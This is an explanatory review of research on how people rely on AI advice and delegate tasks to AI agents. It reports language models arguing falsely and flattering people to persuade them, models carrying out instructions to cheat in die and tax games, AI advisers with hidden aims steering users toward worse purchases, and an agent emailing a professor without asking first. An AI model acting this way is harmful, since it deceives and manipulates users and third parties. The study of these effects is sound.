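Even an assistant that earns no commission is sometimes wrong, so its users have to decide which of its answers to follow. Appropriate reliance means following the assistant's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance.

### Two ratios instead of one score

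To measure reliance, researchers need to know what a person would have answered alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people answer a question, show them the AI's advice and then let them change their answer. The first answer and the advice can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations for a yes-or-no question:

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
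|---|---|---|
| First answer is wrong | Switching is appropriate; keeping the first answer is underreliance | The two agree, so the case doesn't count |
| First answer is right | The two agree, so the case doesn't count | Keeping the first answer is appropriate; switching is overreliance |

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the cases of agreement because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or on herself. They calculate one ratio for each of the other two cases:

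relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Suppose a student answers a set of yes-or-no questions with advice from an assistant. In 25 cases, her first answer is wrong and the advice is right. She switches in 15 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 15/25, or 0.60. In another 10 cases, her first answer is right and the advice is wrong. She keeps her answer in 4 of them, so her relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.40.

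She therefore switched 60% of the time both when the advice was right and when it was wrong. On average, she would have done as well by following the advice in a random 60% of cases. A classmate facing the same 35 disagreements might also switch 21 times, but always to the right advice. Both students would have switched in 21 of 35 cases, a share that *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the switch fraction, but the first student would end up with 19 right answers and the classmate with 31.

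A single trust score can hide this difference just as the switch fraction does. Both students might rate their trust in the assistant at 5 out of 7, since they followed it equally often. In a study by Schemmer and colleagues, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with AI advice that was wrong half the time. For about half of the participants, the system also highlighted the words that had influenced its advice. Relative AI reliance was 30% without the highlighting and 39% with it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, while relative self-reliance barely differed (72% and 69%). Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without highlighting and 4.40 with it, so measuring only trust would have suggested that the highlighting had no effect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on an AI system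 explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice.

Adding the two ratios gives a rough idea of whether people can tell good advice from bad. Someone who switches regardless of the advice's quality gets a total of 1, as the first student did, and someone who judges it perfectly gets 2. The people judging hotel reviews had totals of 1.01 without the highlighting and 1.08 with it. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), people who answered law-school admission questions with advice from a language model scored 0.66 and 0.44, a total of 1.10. Even these totals may slightly overstate this ability. If people feel surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones, they will keep the right ones more often, even without judging the advice.

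A perfect total is not always a sensible aim. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time, its user is right 60% of the time, and she can't notice any pattern in its mistakes. She will do best by always following it, even though her relative self-reliance will then be zero. Schemmer and colleagues therefore set a practical standard that a person with advice should do better than either the person or the AI alone. Neither group in their experiment met it. Researchers also haven't settled on one scheme for classifying reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) compares several. When someone starts wrong, gets wrong advice and still ends up right, one scheme counts this as appropriate reliance, another as "beneficial under-reliance", and a third leaves it out.

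### Aversion and appreciation

Before chatbots, much of the research was about the simpler question of whether people prefer advice from an algorithm or a person. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. In the first of their five studies, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer and used application data to forecast how well business students had done. Some began by making 15 practice forecasts, some saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model, some did both and some did neither. Everyone who practised or watched also saw the students' real results. All the participants then forecast results for ten new students, after choosing whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's.

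The model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.53 with the real results, compared with 0.16 for people's forecasts. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had seen no forecasts, even if they had seen it do better than they did. Their confidence in it averaged 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.0 among those who had seen no forecasts. Seeing their own, larger mistakes did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves.

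In apparent contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found across several experiments that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. This held when people estimated something from a picture, forecast the popularity of songs and predicted romantic attraction. For romantic attraction, other researchers had expected people to prefer a human adviser, according to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020).

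The two results are compatible because Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In the study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had seen no forecasts were also more confident in the model than in themselves (3.0 against 2.7). *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes the same pattern in other research, where people often expect algorithms to be nearly perfect and then quickly lose trust in them after an error.

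It also matters whom the algorithm would replace. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants seemed more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves. Experienced forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate. People may also judge an algorithm's mistakes more harshly because they think of human judgment as the conventional method, a possibility that Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler studied in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*.

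Algorithm aversion and appreciation describe how much people follow algorithms, not whether they follow the right advice. The admissions officers who rejected the better model relied on it too little, but preferring an algorithm is a mistake only when it is worse than the alternative.

### An adviser that is never right

Unlike those forecasting models, a chatbot can argue for its answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments testing whether people learn how much to rely on such an adviser. Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth the same size would be smoother. Each question had two possible answers, and students in the first experiment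 got only 49% right.

Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was usually a language model with hidden instructions to argue for a particular answer and permission to make false statements. It built a track record over the first four conversations by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback. The table shows how many adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

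| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Always right so far | Right half the time | Never right so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: language model | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: language model | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: language model | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: language model | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: language model | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

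In the first two experiments, participants felt unsure about the fifth question, so they were easy to sway. Those who got feedback relied less on an adviser that had been wrong four times, although 61% still adopted its next answer. They rated their likelihood of following this adviser in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no difference.

The first two experiments ran at different times, so differences between the two sets of students could have affected the comparison. In the third, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. They also made persuasion much harder by choosing as the fifth question the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The adviser argued for the wrong answer, so everyone who switched was overrelying.

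With feedback, 67% of students gave up their correct answer when the adviser had always been right before, compared with 21% when it had never been right. Without feedback, 38% did so with the always-right adviser and 48% with the never-right one. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the safest conclusion is that students without feedback could not tell the two advisers apart.

The 67% figure also shows a limit of learning from a track record. People can use a record to decide how often to follow an adviser, but not to predict which of its answers will be wrong. Students had good reason to believe an adviser that had been right four times out of four, so most of them were unprepared for its first mistake.

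Some students in the third experiment received only a one-line hint that stated an answer without defending it. On the fifth question, 17% adopted the hint's answer, compared with 42% after a conversation. When students received feedback, the source's record affected whether they followed hints too (25% did after a good record and 6% after a poor one). Students may therefore have learned only that one source was reliable and another was not, without forming anything like a personal relationship with the chatbot.

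#### Language models against people

In the fourth experiment, adults recruited online got advice from either a language model or another participant, and all of them received feedback. Over the five questions, they ended up agreeing with language models 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. Language models already had an advantage in the first conversation, before any adviser had a track record. A perfect record made language models more persuasive on the last question than a mixed record did, but made no significant difference for human advisers.

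The human advisers were not experts. They had to defend an answer the researchers assigned, which contradicted their own answer about half the time. Even when defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the language model. One of them wrote that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall". The experiment shows that a language model can out-argue an unprepared stranger on science questions, which is a weaker result than out-arguing a doctor or a physics teacher.

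Jones and colleagues' participants mostly relied on the language models from the start, and relied on them less only when they saw mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also began with high expectations, but they could simply choose their own forecasts, whereas those in Jones and colleagues' work had to stick to their own judgment while the adviser kept giving them reasons to change it.

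#### Flattery

Jones and colleagues also used a language model to label 3,563 conversations for features such as flattery, mathematical arguments and appeals to authority. Flattery was the strategy most closely tied to persuasion. After controlling for the other features, the odds of persuading someone were 1.83 times as high when the adviser flattered them. If an adviser persuaded half of its listeners without flattery, that would correspond to about 65% with it. Misleading statements had the next strongest link, with odds 1.58 times as high.

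An adviser might flatter someone because she is already coming round to its view. To reduce this problem, the researchers looked separately at the adviser's first message and found that flattery there also predicted success. But they didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the success. Flattery is clearly not essential, since GPT-5, the model in the fourth experiment, was still very persuasive when it flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions in the earlier experiments.

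### Why feedback makes the difference

Participants without feedback did notice some bad arguments. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Yet those whose adviser had never been right were no more sceptical of it by the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Without the correct answer, someone who disagrees with an adviser can't be sure which of them is wrong.

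The design of the experiments also made the advisers unusually hard to tell apart. The first four questions were two that the participant had confidently got right and two that she had confidently got wrong. An always-right adviser agreed with her on the first pair and disagreed on the second, and a never-right adviser did the reverse, so both agreed with her twice and disagreed with her twice. Someone who is usually right when she feels sure would have a better chance of spotting a bad adviser, because it would contradict her more often.

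Jones and colleagues discuss earlier experiments which found that people could sometimes judge human advisers' advice without feedback. In one, participants guessed the dates of historical events. An adviser who dated the US constitution to 1450 would obviously know little history, and one who offered a range of 900 years would obviously be unsure. An adviser choosing between two answers can't reveal ignorance or uncertainty in this way, and a language model can make a wrong choice sound reasonable.

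Some false answers are still hard to defend. The researchers had some advisers argue that a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its ten-day size on day five, when the correct answer is day nine. GPT-4.5 gave up this position in 54% of those conversations. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, although the researchers had by then removed the questions that produced the most concessions.

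Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more accurate first answers but were no harder to persuade. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, by about four percentage points for a typical difference in that enjoyment.

In daily life, users get prompt and clear feedback on only some of what they ask. A programmer can find out in seconds whether suggested code runs, but may not find out for months whether it is secure. Advice about diet, careers or investments may take years to prove right or wrong. If an applicant follows an assistant's suggestions for a cover letter and doesn't get the job, the letter may have been bad, or another candidate may have been better. Many questions about history or other people's motives never get a definite answer, and some choices have no right answer. Underreliance is especially hard to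 notice, because people who reject good advice often never find out what would have happened if they had taken it.

Jones and colleagues' percentages are a poor guide to how often people follow bad advice at home. The participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, had only five short conversations and answered questions they had little stake in. Their advisers were trying to mislead them, whereas an ordinary assistant's mistakes are usually accidental. But the reason for the result also applies outside the laboratory, because people often consult assistants about things they don't know, so they can't easily correct the advice.

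### Long answers and confident wording

A user who gets no feedback has to judge an answer partly by how it reads. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, measured by the probability it assigned to each possible answer. Researchers can read these probabilities directly, but users normally can't see them. The researchers showed 301 Americans answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, usually with an explanation. Each person estimated how likely each of 40 answers was to be correct.

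One test was whether confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's internal probability was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities contained information about which answers were less reliable, but their explanations did not convey it. On the multiple-choice questions, people also generally overestimated the models' accuracy. For GPT-3.5, their confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic.

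In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the answers. People were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure", more confident in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident in those worded as "sure". Longer explanations also made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The long versions typically had 64 to 115 words, while the shortest had about nine and gave only the answer and a statement of certainty.

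Wording that conveys certainty can help users if it is accurate. When the researchers analysed only the cases where the stated certainty matched the model's internal probability, people's confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most participants lacked the knowledge to find a better answer. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Outside an experiment, a user who learns that an answer is doubtful can at least look it up.

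Steyvers and colleagues suspect that training on people's ratings may make explanations too convincing, because people tend to prefer long, detailed answers. Their experiments did not test this, and the models they used are now old.

More recent experiments suggest that explanations can still increase reliance without improving judgment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points. But there was no sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. People rejected wrong advice 40% of the time without explanations and 38% of the time with them. If most advice is right, following it more often will raise the rate of appropriate reliance, even if people are no better at catching mistakes.

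## Deciding what to hand over

Wrong advice does no harm until somebody follows it. A student whose assistant tells her that her report is due on Friday, when it is due on Thursday, can still check the date. If an agent has already emailed her professor to promise the report for Friday, she can only apologise. Someone taking advice has to judge whether it is right, while someone delegating has to judge whether the agent should act at all, usually before seeing what it will do.

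Researchers study advice by comparing a person's first answer with her final one. This method works less well for delegation, because someone who hands over a task may never form an answer of her own. She may also object to an action the assistant took even if it went well.

### Why managers keep work for themselves

Milewski and Lewis used research on managers to explain why people hold on to work that others could do, and what this means for software agents. Explaining a job and checking the result can take longer than doing it, especially when the job comes up only once. The manager also remains accountable for the work whether or not she delegates it.

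Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, cite Milewski and Lewis for the point that people may not want to delegate to a machine when trust or confidence is low, or when automation is unnecessary or adds nothing useful. Low trust can perpetuate itself because an agent, like an employee, can't show that it could have done work it was never given.

Delegating to an AI agent is easier in some ways than delegating to a person. An agent can start at midnight and doesn't need tactful handling. But it may guess when an instruction is unclear, whereas a good employee asks and still remembers the answer a year later.

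### A rule for a single task

A simple rule weighs these costs against the benefits. Delegate if

pB − (1 − p)L − m > qB − (1 − q)L − t

where p is the agent's chance of success and q is the user's own. B is the benefit of success and L is the loss from failure. The cost of instructing the agent and checking its work is m, and the cost of doing the task oneself is t.

Suppose a café owner needs to send an order to a supplier, and a correct order is worth $20 to her. Writing it herself would take $12 worth of her time, while instructing an agent would take $3 worth. She gets such orders right 98% of the time, and the agent 90%. A mistake costs her $10 if she can return the wrong goods, but $200 if they are perishable.

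| Loss from a mistake | Delegating | Doing it herself |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 18 − 1 − 3 = 14 | 19.6 − 0.2 − 12 = 7.4 |
| $200 | 18 − 20 − 3 = −5 | 19.6 − 4 − 12 = 3.6 |

She should delegate the first order and write the second herself. If the goods are perishable, ordering nothing would be better than leaving the order to the agent.

The rule is easier to understand in another form:

t − m > (q − p)(B + L)

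The left side is what she saves by delegating, here $9. The right side is the drop in the chance of success, multiplied by everything that depends on success. The two sides are equal when a mistake costs $92.50. High stakes favour doing a task oneself only when one is better at it than the agent. If the agent were equally good, the right side would be zero and the size of the loss wouldn't matter. If it were better, a larger loss would be a reason to delegate.

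The owner also has to estimate p, and her estimate must be more precise when mistakes cost more. When a mistake costs $10, delegating pays as long as the agent is right more than 68% of the time, so a rough estimate is enough. When a mistake costs $200, the threshold rises to about 94%. After twenty orders, she would have little chance of telling an agent that is right 94% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time. Her estimate may also partly reflect how well the agent did on an unrelated task.

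Checking can change which option is best. Suppose reading each order before it goes out costs another $2 and raises the chance of success to 97%. For perishable goods, delegating with a check is then worth 19.4 − 6 − 5 = $8.40, more than either of the other options. For returnable goods it is worth $14.10, only ten cents more than delegating without a check. A person who insists on approving some actions but not others may therefore be consistent.

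The rule treats work as a burden, although people enjoy some tasks and want to learn from doing others. It also has no term for privacy, which matters if the agent has to read the owner's bank statements to place the order. One could include both by making t negative for a task she likes and raising m to account for the reduced privacy. Responsibility and authority are harder to include. L covers only her own losses, so an agent that cheated the supplier on her behalf would look like a success. She can use the rule to judge whether an action would be worthwhile, but not whether she has permitted it.

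### What people say they would delegate

Lubars and Tan proposed four factors to explain which tasks people would hand to AI. Motivation is how much someone wants to do the task herself. Difficulty is what the task demands, including effort, training and social skill. Risk covers how likely failure is, how much harm it would do and whether someone would be held responsible for it. Trust covers whether the AI can do the task, whether it will protect the person's interests and whether she needs it to explain itself.

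To test this framework, Lubars and Tan collected about 1,000 responses from American online workers, each of whom rated one of 100 tasks. Half the responses were about tasks the respondents would do themselves, and half were about tasks they would ask someone else to do, such as diagnosing an illness. Respondents then chose between no AI, a person leading with AI help, AI leading with a person's help, and AI alone. They most often wanted a person to lead with AI help. When the researchers averaged the answers for each task, AI alone was not the preferred option for any of the 100.

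Willingness to delegate was most closely linked to the belief that AI could do the task reliably, with a correlation of 0.52 for people's own tasks and 0.59 for other people's. The belief that AI would protect their interests came next (0.48 and 0.52). Respondents were less willing to delegate tasks that called for social skills or creativity. On a scale from 1 (no AI) to 4 (AI alone), diagnosing cancer scored 2.0, while explaining the diagnosis to the patient scored 1.4.

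Lubars and Tan found no statistically significant link between risk and willingness to delegate after correcting for the number of tests they ran. This result could still fit the decision rule, in which a larger loss can reverse the decision but counts against delegating only if the user is better at the task. When the AI is better, higher risk would favour delegating, so the two effects could cancel out. Testing this would require analysing risk and ability in combination, and they had too little data for that.

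They also acknowledge that the survey may overstate the importance of trust. Respondents rated their trust in AI for a task shortly before saying how much AI they wanted, and may have tried to keep the two answers consistent.

Enjoyment seemed to matter in some cases. Respondents were less willing to delegate reading a bedtime story to their child (1.8) than scheduling an important business meeting (3.0), even though they saw more risk in the meeting. They were also far more motivated to read the story (4.8 out of 5, against 2.6). Only about five people rated each task, so this comparison is mainly illustrative.

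#### Nine areas of life

Language models have since made many of those hypothetical agents real. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults between April and July 2026 about 45 possible uses of an agent across nine areas of life. Each person rated one randomly chosen use from each area. The main question was how much of each task participants would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

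| Area | One of the five tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Booking flights and hotels | 2.40 |
| Communication | Scheduling appointments | 2.37 |
| Learning | Practising a language | 2.26 |
| Household | Finding recipes | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | Cancelling unused subscriptions | 2.07 |
| Work | Applying for jobs | 1.96 |
| Physical health | Keeping track of medication | 1.95 |
| Creative work | Editing videos | 1.93 |
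| Mental health | Keeping a journal | 1.51 |

Respondents disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. They wanted to hand over the entire task in 25% of answers about communication and 10% of answers about mental health. For mental health, 32% wanted no AI at all, while about two-thirds would accept at least a little.

Trust was again the best predictor of how much automation people wanted. Among otherwise similar answers, respondents who trusted the agent one point more on a five-point scale wanted about half a point more automation. People also wanted more if they had already used AI for the task or expected to save money. They wanted less if they worried that life would become less exciting or fulfilling, but a point of worry made only about a sixth as much difference as a point of trust.

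Privacy concern was highest for mental health and finance and lowest for learning, but it did not predict how much people wanted to automate once the analysis accounted for their other answers. Privacy could still matter to them, because the analysis compared people who trusted the agent equally, and people who worry about their data may trust it less for that reason. The analysis also set aside average differences between the nine areas, which may be where privacy has much of its effect.

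The median respondent would pay $10 to have a task automated once, and 29% of answers were zero. For tasks worth this little, a few minutes of explaining and checking could use up the whole gain.

Wheeler and colleagues also asked people who wanted some automation to describe how the agent should do the task. In 66% of the usable answers, people wanted it to help or advise them, and in 48% they wanted it to do the task itself. A quarter of the answers included both. One person wanted an agent to find an appointment but "ask for my approval before confirming" it. The researchers call this bounded autonomy, meaning the agent does much of the work and the person makes the final decision.

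The idea fits the quoted answers, but only 9% of answers explicitly asked for review, approval or a final decision. The question didn't mention approval, so other respondents may have taken it for granted. Most respondents used AI regularly, but they were imagining these agents rather than using them. People may not think to ask for a confirmation step until they have seen an agent act without one.

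### Objecting to an action that went well

The students who used OpenClaw felt delegation regret when it emailed a professor without showing them a draft. A student with delegation regret may know exactly what the agent did and think it did it well, but still wish it had asked first. One student thought that sending an unchecked email was risky, "but it did a good job with the information provided". Pochampally and colleagues distinguish this regret from two more familiar complaints about automation. One is about errors, such as an email that names the wrong project. The other is what aviation researchers call automation surprise, when cockpit automation does something correct but unexpected and pilots can't tell what it did or why.

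Higher stakes don't seem to be enough to produce this reaction. In another task, the agent identified which version of an assignment to submit and checked that nothing was missing. The researchers considered this the task with the highest stakes, because a mistake could mean handing in the wrong file for a grade. On average, students rated their desire for the agent to ask first at 2.40 out of 5, compared with 4.65 for the email, and they trusted the agent more than they did with the email. They responded similarly when the agent recommended one of three internships.

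Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to someone else. That is plausible, but the tasks being compared also differed in other ways. The agent only named the file, and the student would still have had to submit it herself. She was in effect getting advice, and could catch any mistake before it mattered. The email also involved her relationship with a professor, so the study can't show which of these differences was responsible.

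Some objections that seem to be about authority may be about quality. The student who told the agent to send the email but still expected to review it explained, "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context". The decision rule can account for this worry, because an agent that doesn't know everything she wants is less likely to succeed. An objection purely about authority would remain even if she knew the email would match, word for word, what she would have written. People might feel this way about an apology or a resignation, which is supposed to come from them personally. The study did not separate the two kinds of objection.

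The study also had a small, unusual sample of computer science students at one university, who knew the email was going to a test account. The researchers expect a stronger reaction when the consequences are real. Nobody has yet repeated the email task with an agent that asks first, which would show how much dissatisfaction a preview removes and how much irritation it adds.

### What people do when an agent is available

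People's survey answers and ratings can differ from their behaviour. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) recorded how 73 undergraduates carried out 16 tasks in a system for managing a website, such as writing a post or deleting a user. One group had only the usual menus and forms. A second could also give instructions to an AI agent, and a third had the same agent but was told to rely on it as much as possible.

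People used the agent as much to delete records as to read them, even though a mistaken deletion would do more damage. They sent it an average of 0.39 messages per task for each, compared with 0.35 for creating records and 0.25 for changing them. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. Differences between people were much larger, accounting for about half of the variation in how much they used the agent. Some of those told to rely on it hardly used it.

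This doesn't show that people ignore risk, because the records belonged to an experiment and deleting the wrong one would have mattered little to the participants. Counting messages is also a crude measure, as Dizon and colleagues acknowledge. A careful user who sends three messages to make sure they are deleting the right record might appear more willing to delegate than a careless user who deletes it with one.

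Lubars and Tan also found that respondents rating the same task agreed very little about how much AI they wanted, which makes the large differences between people easier to believe. Cleaning the house and breaking up with a partner were two of the tasks that divided people most. These differences are consistent with the finding that the wishes of students who used OpenClaw depended heavily on the task. One person can be more willing than another to delegate in general, while both become stricter about an email to a professor. None of the website tasks required anything like writing to a professor.

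The agent saved effort but not time. Students told to rely on it made 5.7 clicks per task, compared with 10.0 for those without it, but both groups took about the same time on average (47 and 48 seconds). For tasks this short, writing a request and confirming the result took about as long as doing the job, so m in the decision rule was about as large as t if only time counts. Someone who finds menus tiresome might still prefer the agent.

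#### Approving less and interrupting more

People who use an agent for months may also change how they supervise it. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints Anthropic's study of how people use Claude Code, its programming agent. By default, users have to approve each action, but they can turn this off. Blockchain News reports that new users let the agent run without any individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

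These figures are compatible because interrupting replaces approving. A user who approves every step can stop the agent by saying no, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she lets it run, interrupting is her only way to stop it. Checking this way takes less effort, which lowers m in the decision rule and keeps some of the protection.

Anthropic says the gradual shift suggests "a steady accumulation of trust", but notes that it may partly reflect users adjusting the settings to suit their preferences. There may also be a selection effect, since people who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the agent enough to keep using it. Supervising in this way is also safer in programming, where the user can usually undo a bad edit, than in tasks like sending email, where interrupting the agent a second too late doesn't undo the action.

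### Delegating a lie

Delegation can also make it easier for people to get something done that they would be ashamed to do themselves. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 13 experiments. Most used a game in which people roll a die in private and report the result, earning from one cent for a one to six cents for a six.

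In the first study, 597 people each had ten die rolls to report. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it and instructed it in one of three ways. They could write a rule for each number, such as "if the die shows 2, report 2". They could choose one of three sets of example reports for the machine to learn from, ranging from honest to completely dishonest. Or they could set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

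| How people reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Themselves | About 95% |
| Machine with explicit rules | About 75% |
| Machine trained on chosen examples | About 50% |
| Machine with a goal dial | About 15% |

The less precisely people had to say what the machine should do, the more they cheated. Köbis and colleagues explain this by people's reluctance to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" is plainly telling the machine to lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell herself that she only asked for a good result. The pattern held when the researchers relabelled the dial, and again in a second study in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did so, though they may differ from those who didn't.

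The form of the instructions affected people's honesty much more than whether the agent was a person or a machine. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they asked human agents to cheat about as often as they asked language models. In a later experiment about declaring income for tax, participants asked human agents to declare 85% of it on average and machines to declare 83%.

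Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat completely, even though refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 95% of them in the die game and about 60% in the tax experiment. Developers have since replaced all four models tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), so these rates may not apply to current ones. A general reminder about honesty reduced cheating somewhat, but ending each user's instructions with an explicit ban on misreporting the die worked best.

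A manager who wants a false expense report has to ask an employee to write it, and the employee may refuse or tell others. She loses that safeguard if she replaces the employee with an agent that obeys. Under the decision rule, the agent's obedience would count as a higher chance of success. The rule would also leave out the loss to whoever pays the expenses, as it would have left out the loss to the Red Cross, which received the tax in the experiment.

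There is less evidence about how delegation affects the people the delegator deals with. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that people dealing with a language model behaved about as considerately when someone had chosen to delegate to it as when it had been randomly assigned to take over. They also generally thought it appropriate to delegate openly. When the other person couldn't tell whether a human or the model was deciding, participants handed about 41% of their decisions to the model.

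In the experiments on cheating, participants reported for themselves and instructed both human and machine agents. Afterwards, 74% said they would rather do the task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated.

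## When the assistant knows more than its user

People need the most help with work they couldn't do themselves, which is also the work they are least able to check. A café owner who reads her agent's orders before they go out can spot a mistake because she knows what her kitchen needs, but a tenant who asks an assistant to review a lease may not notice if it misses a harmful clause.

Goldman's *Experts* (2001) defines an expert in a subject as someone who has an extensive body of true beliefs about it and the skills to apply them to new questions. Knowing more than other people is not enough. If nearly everyone is badly wrong about a subject, someone who avoids a few of the common errors still isn't an expert in it.

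An assistant without beliefs would fail this definition. *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* describes an alternative, in which an expert is anyone with the capacity to help laypeople cognitively. An assistant could meet that standard whether or not it has beliefs. Under either definition, expertise is limited to a subject, so the assistant may know far less than the tenant about her landlord even if it knows far more about contract law.

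A lawyer could check the assistant's review against what she already knows, but the tenant has no opinions about contract law that she would trust for this. The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that laypeople's reliance on experts is necessarily blind. Goldman disagrees, arguing that a novice who can't follow an expert's reasons may still have evidence that the expert has good ones.

### Five ways to judge an expert

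Goldman imagines a novice choosing between two experts who disagree. The novice might consider the experts' arguments, interests and track records, whether other experts agree with them, and how they are rated by people qualified to judge. All of this evidence is harder to use with an AI assistant, though some of it still helps.

A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true. But she can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and infer that the first knows more. Goldman warns against confusing this with quick, smooth replies, which a well-coached witness can also give. Jones and colleagues found that a language model can give them too while defending a false answer. The tenant could ask her assistant to argue both sides. This might alert her to a clause she had overlooked, but one system would produce both arguments, so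 they couldn't show her which of two experts knows more.

Agreement is informative only if the experts are at least partly independent. Suppose the tenant has no idea whether a clause is enforceable, and her assistant is right about 80% of such questions. Its answer is four times as likely to be right as wrong, so she should be 80% sure of it. If an equally accurate and fully independent assistant agrees, the odds become 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, and she should be about 94% sure. Goldman's general formula for how strongly two agreeing experts support a claim is

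[P(X believes H | H) ÷ P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H)]

where H is the claim and X and Y are the experts. The second bracket is what Y's agreement adds. If Y is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right, that bracket equals 1 and the second opinion is worth nothing. Goldman's example is a guru with slavish followers, whose number is no evidence for what they believe. Asking the same model again in a new window comes close to this. A different answer would show the tenant that the first was unreliable, but the same answer may be the same mistake. Two rival products may also run on one model.

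Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle does not always hold. One reason to doubt it is that some followers choose their leader carefully. If a law firm tested several assistants on old cases before adopting one, its choice is evidence that the assistant is good, even if the firm's staff now repeat whatever it tells them.

The firm is then acting as what Goldman calls a meta-expert, someone who can judge other experts. University degrees and professional licences record such judgments about people, and benchmark scores are the nearest equivalent for assistants. An assistant's abilities are more uneven than a person's, so a high score supports a narrower conclusion than a degree does. The tenant would also have to decide whether the test resembled her lease, which requires some of the knowledge she lacks.

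Goldman considers an expert's interests one of the easier things for a novice to find out about. In one set of studies of new cancer drugs, 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who knows nothing about cancer can take this into account if each study names its sponsor. An assistant's user may not be told whose interests it serves. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about purchases or emotional problems. Some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option, such as a product that locked the buyer into a subscription. These advisers increased the odds that people would prefer a worse option by a factor of roughly five to eight. Yet between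 76% and 87% of participants called them helpful, so an adviser's apparent helpfulness was poor evidence about its interests.

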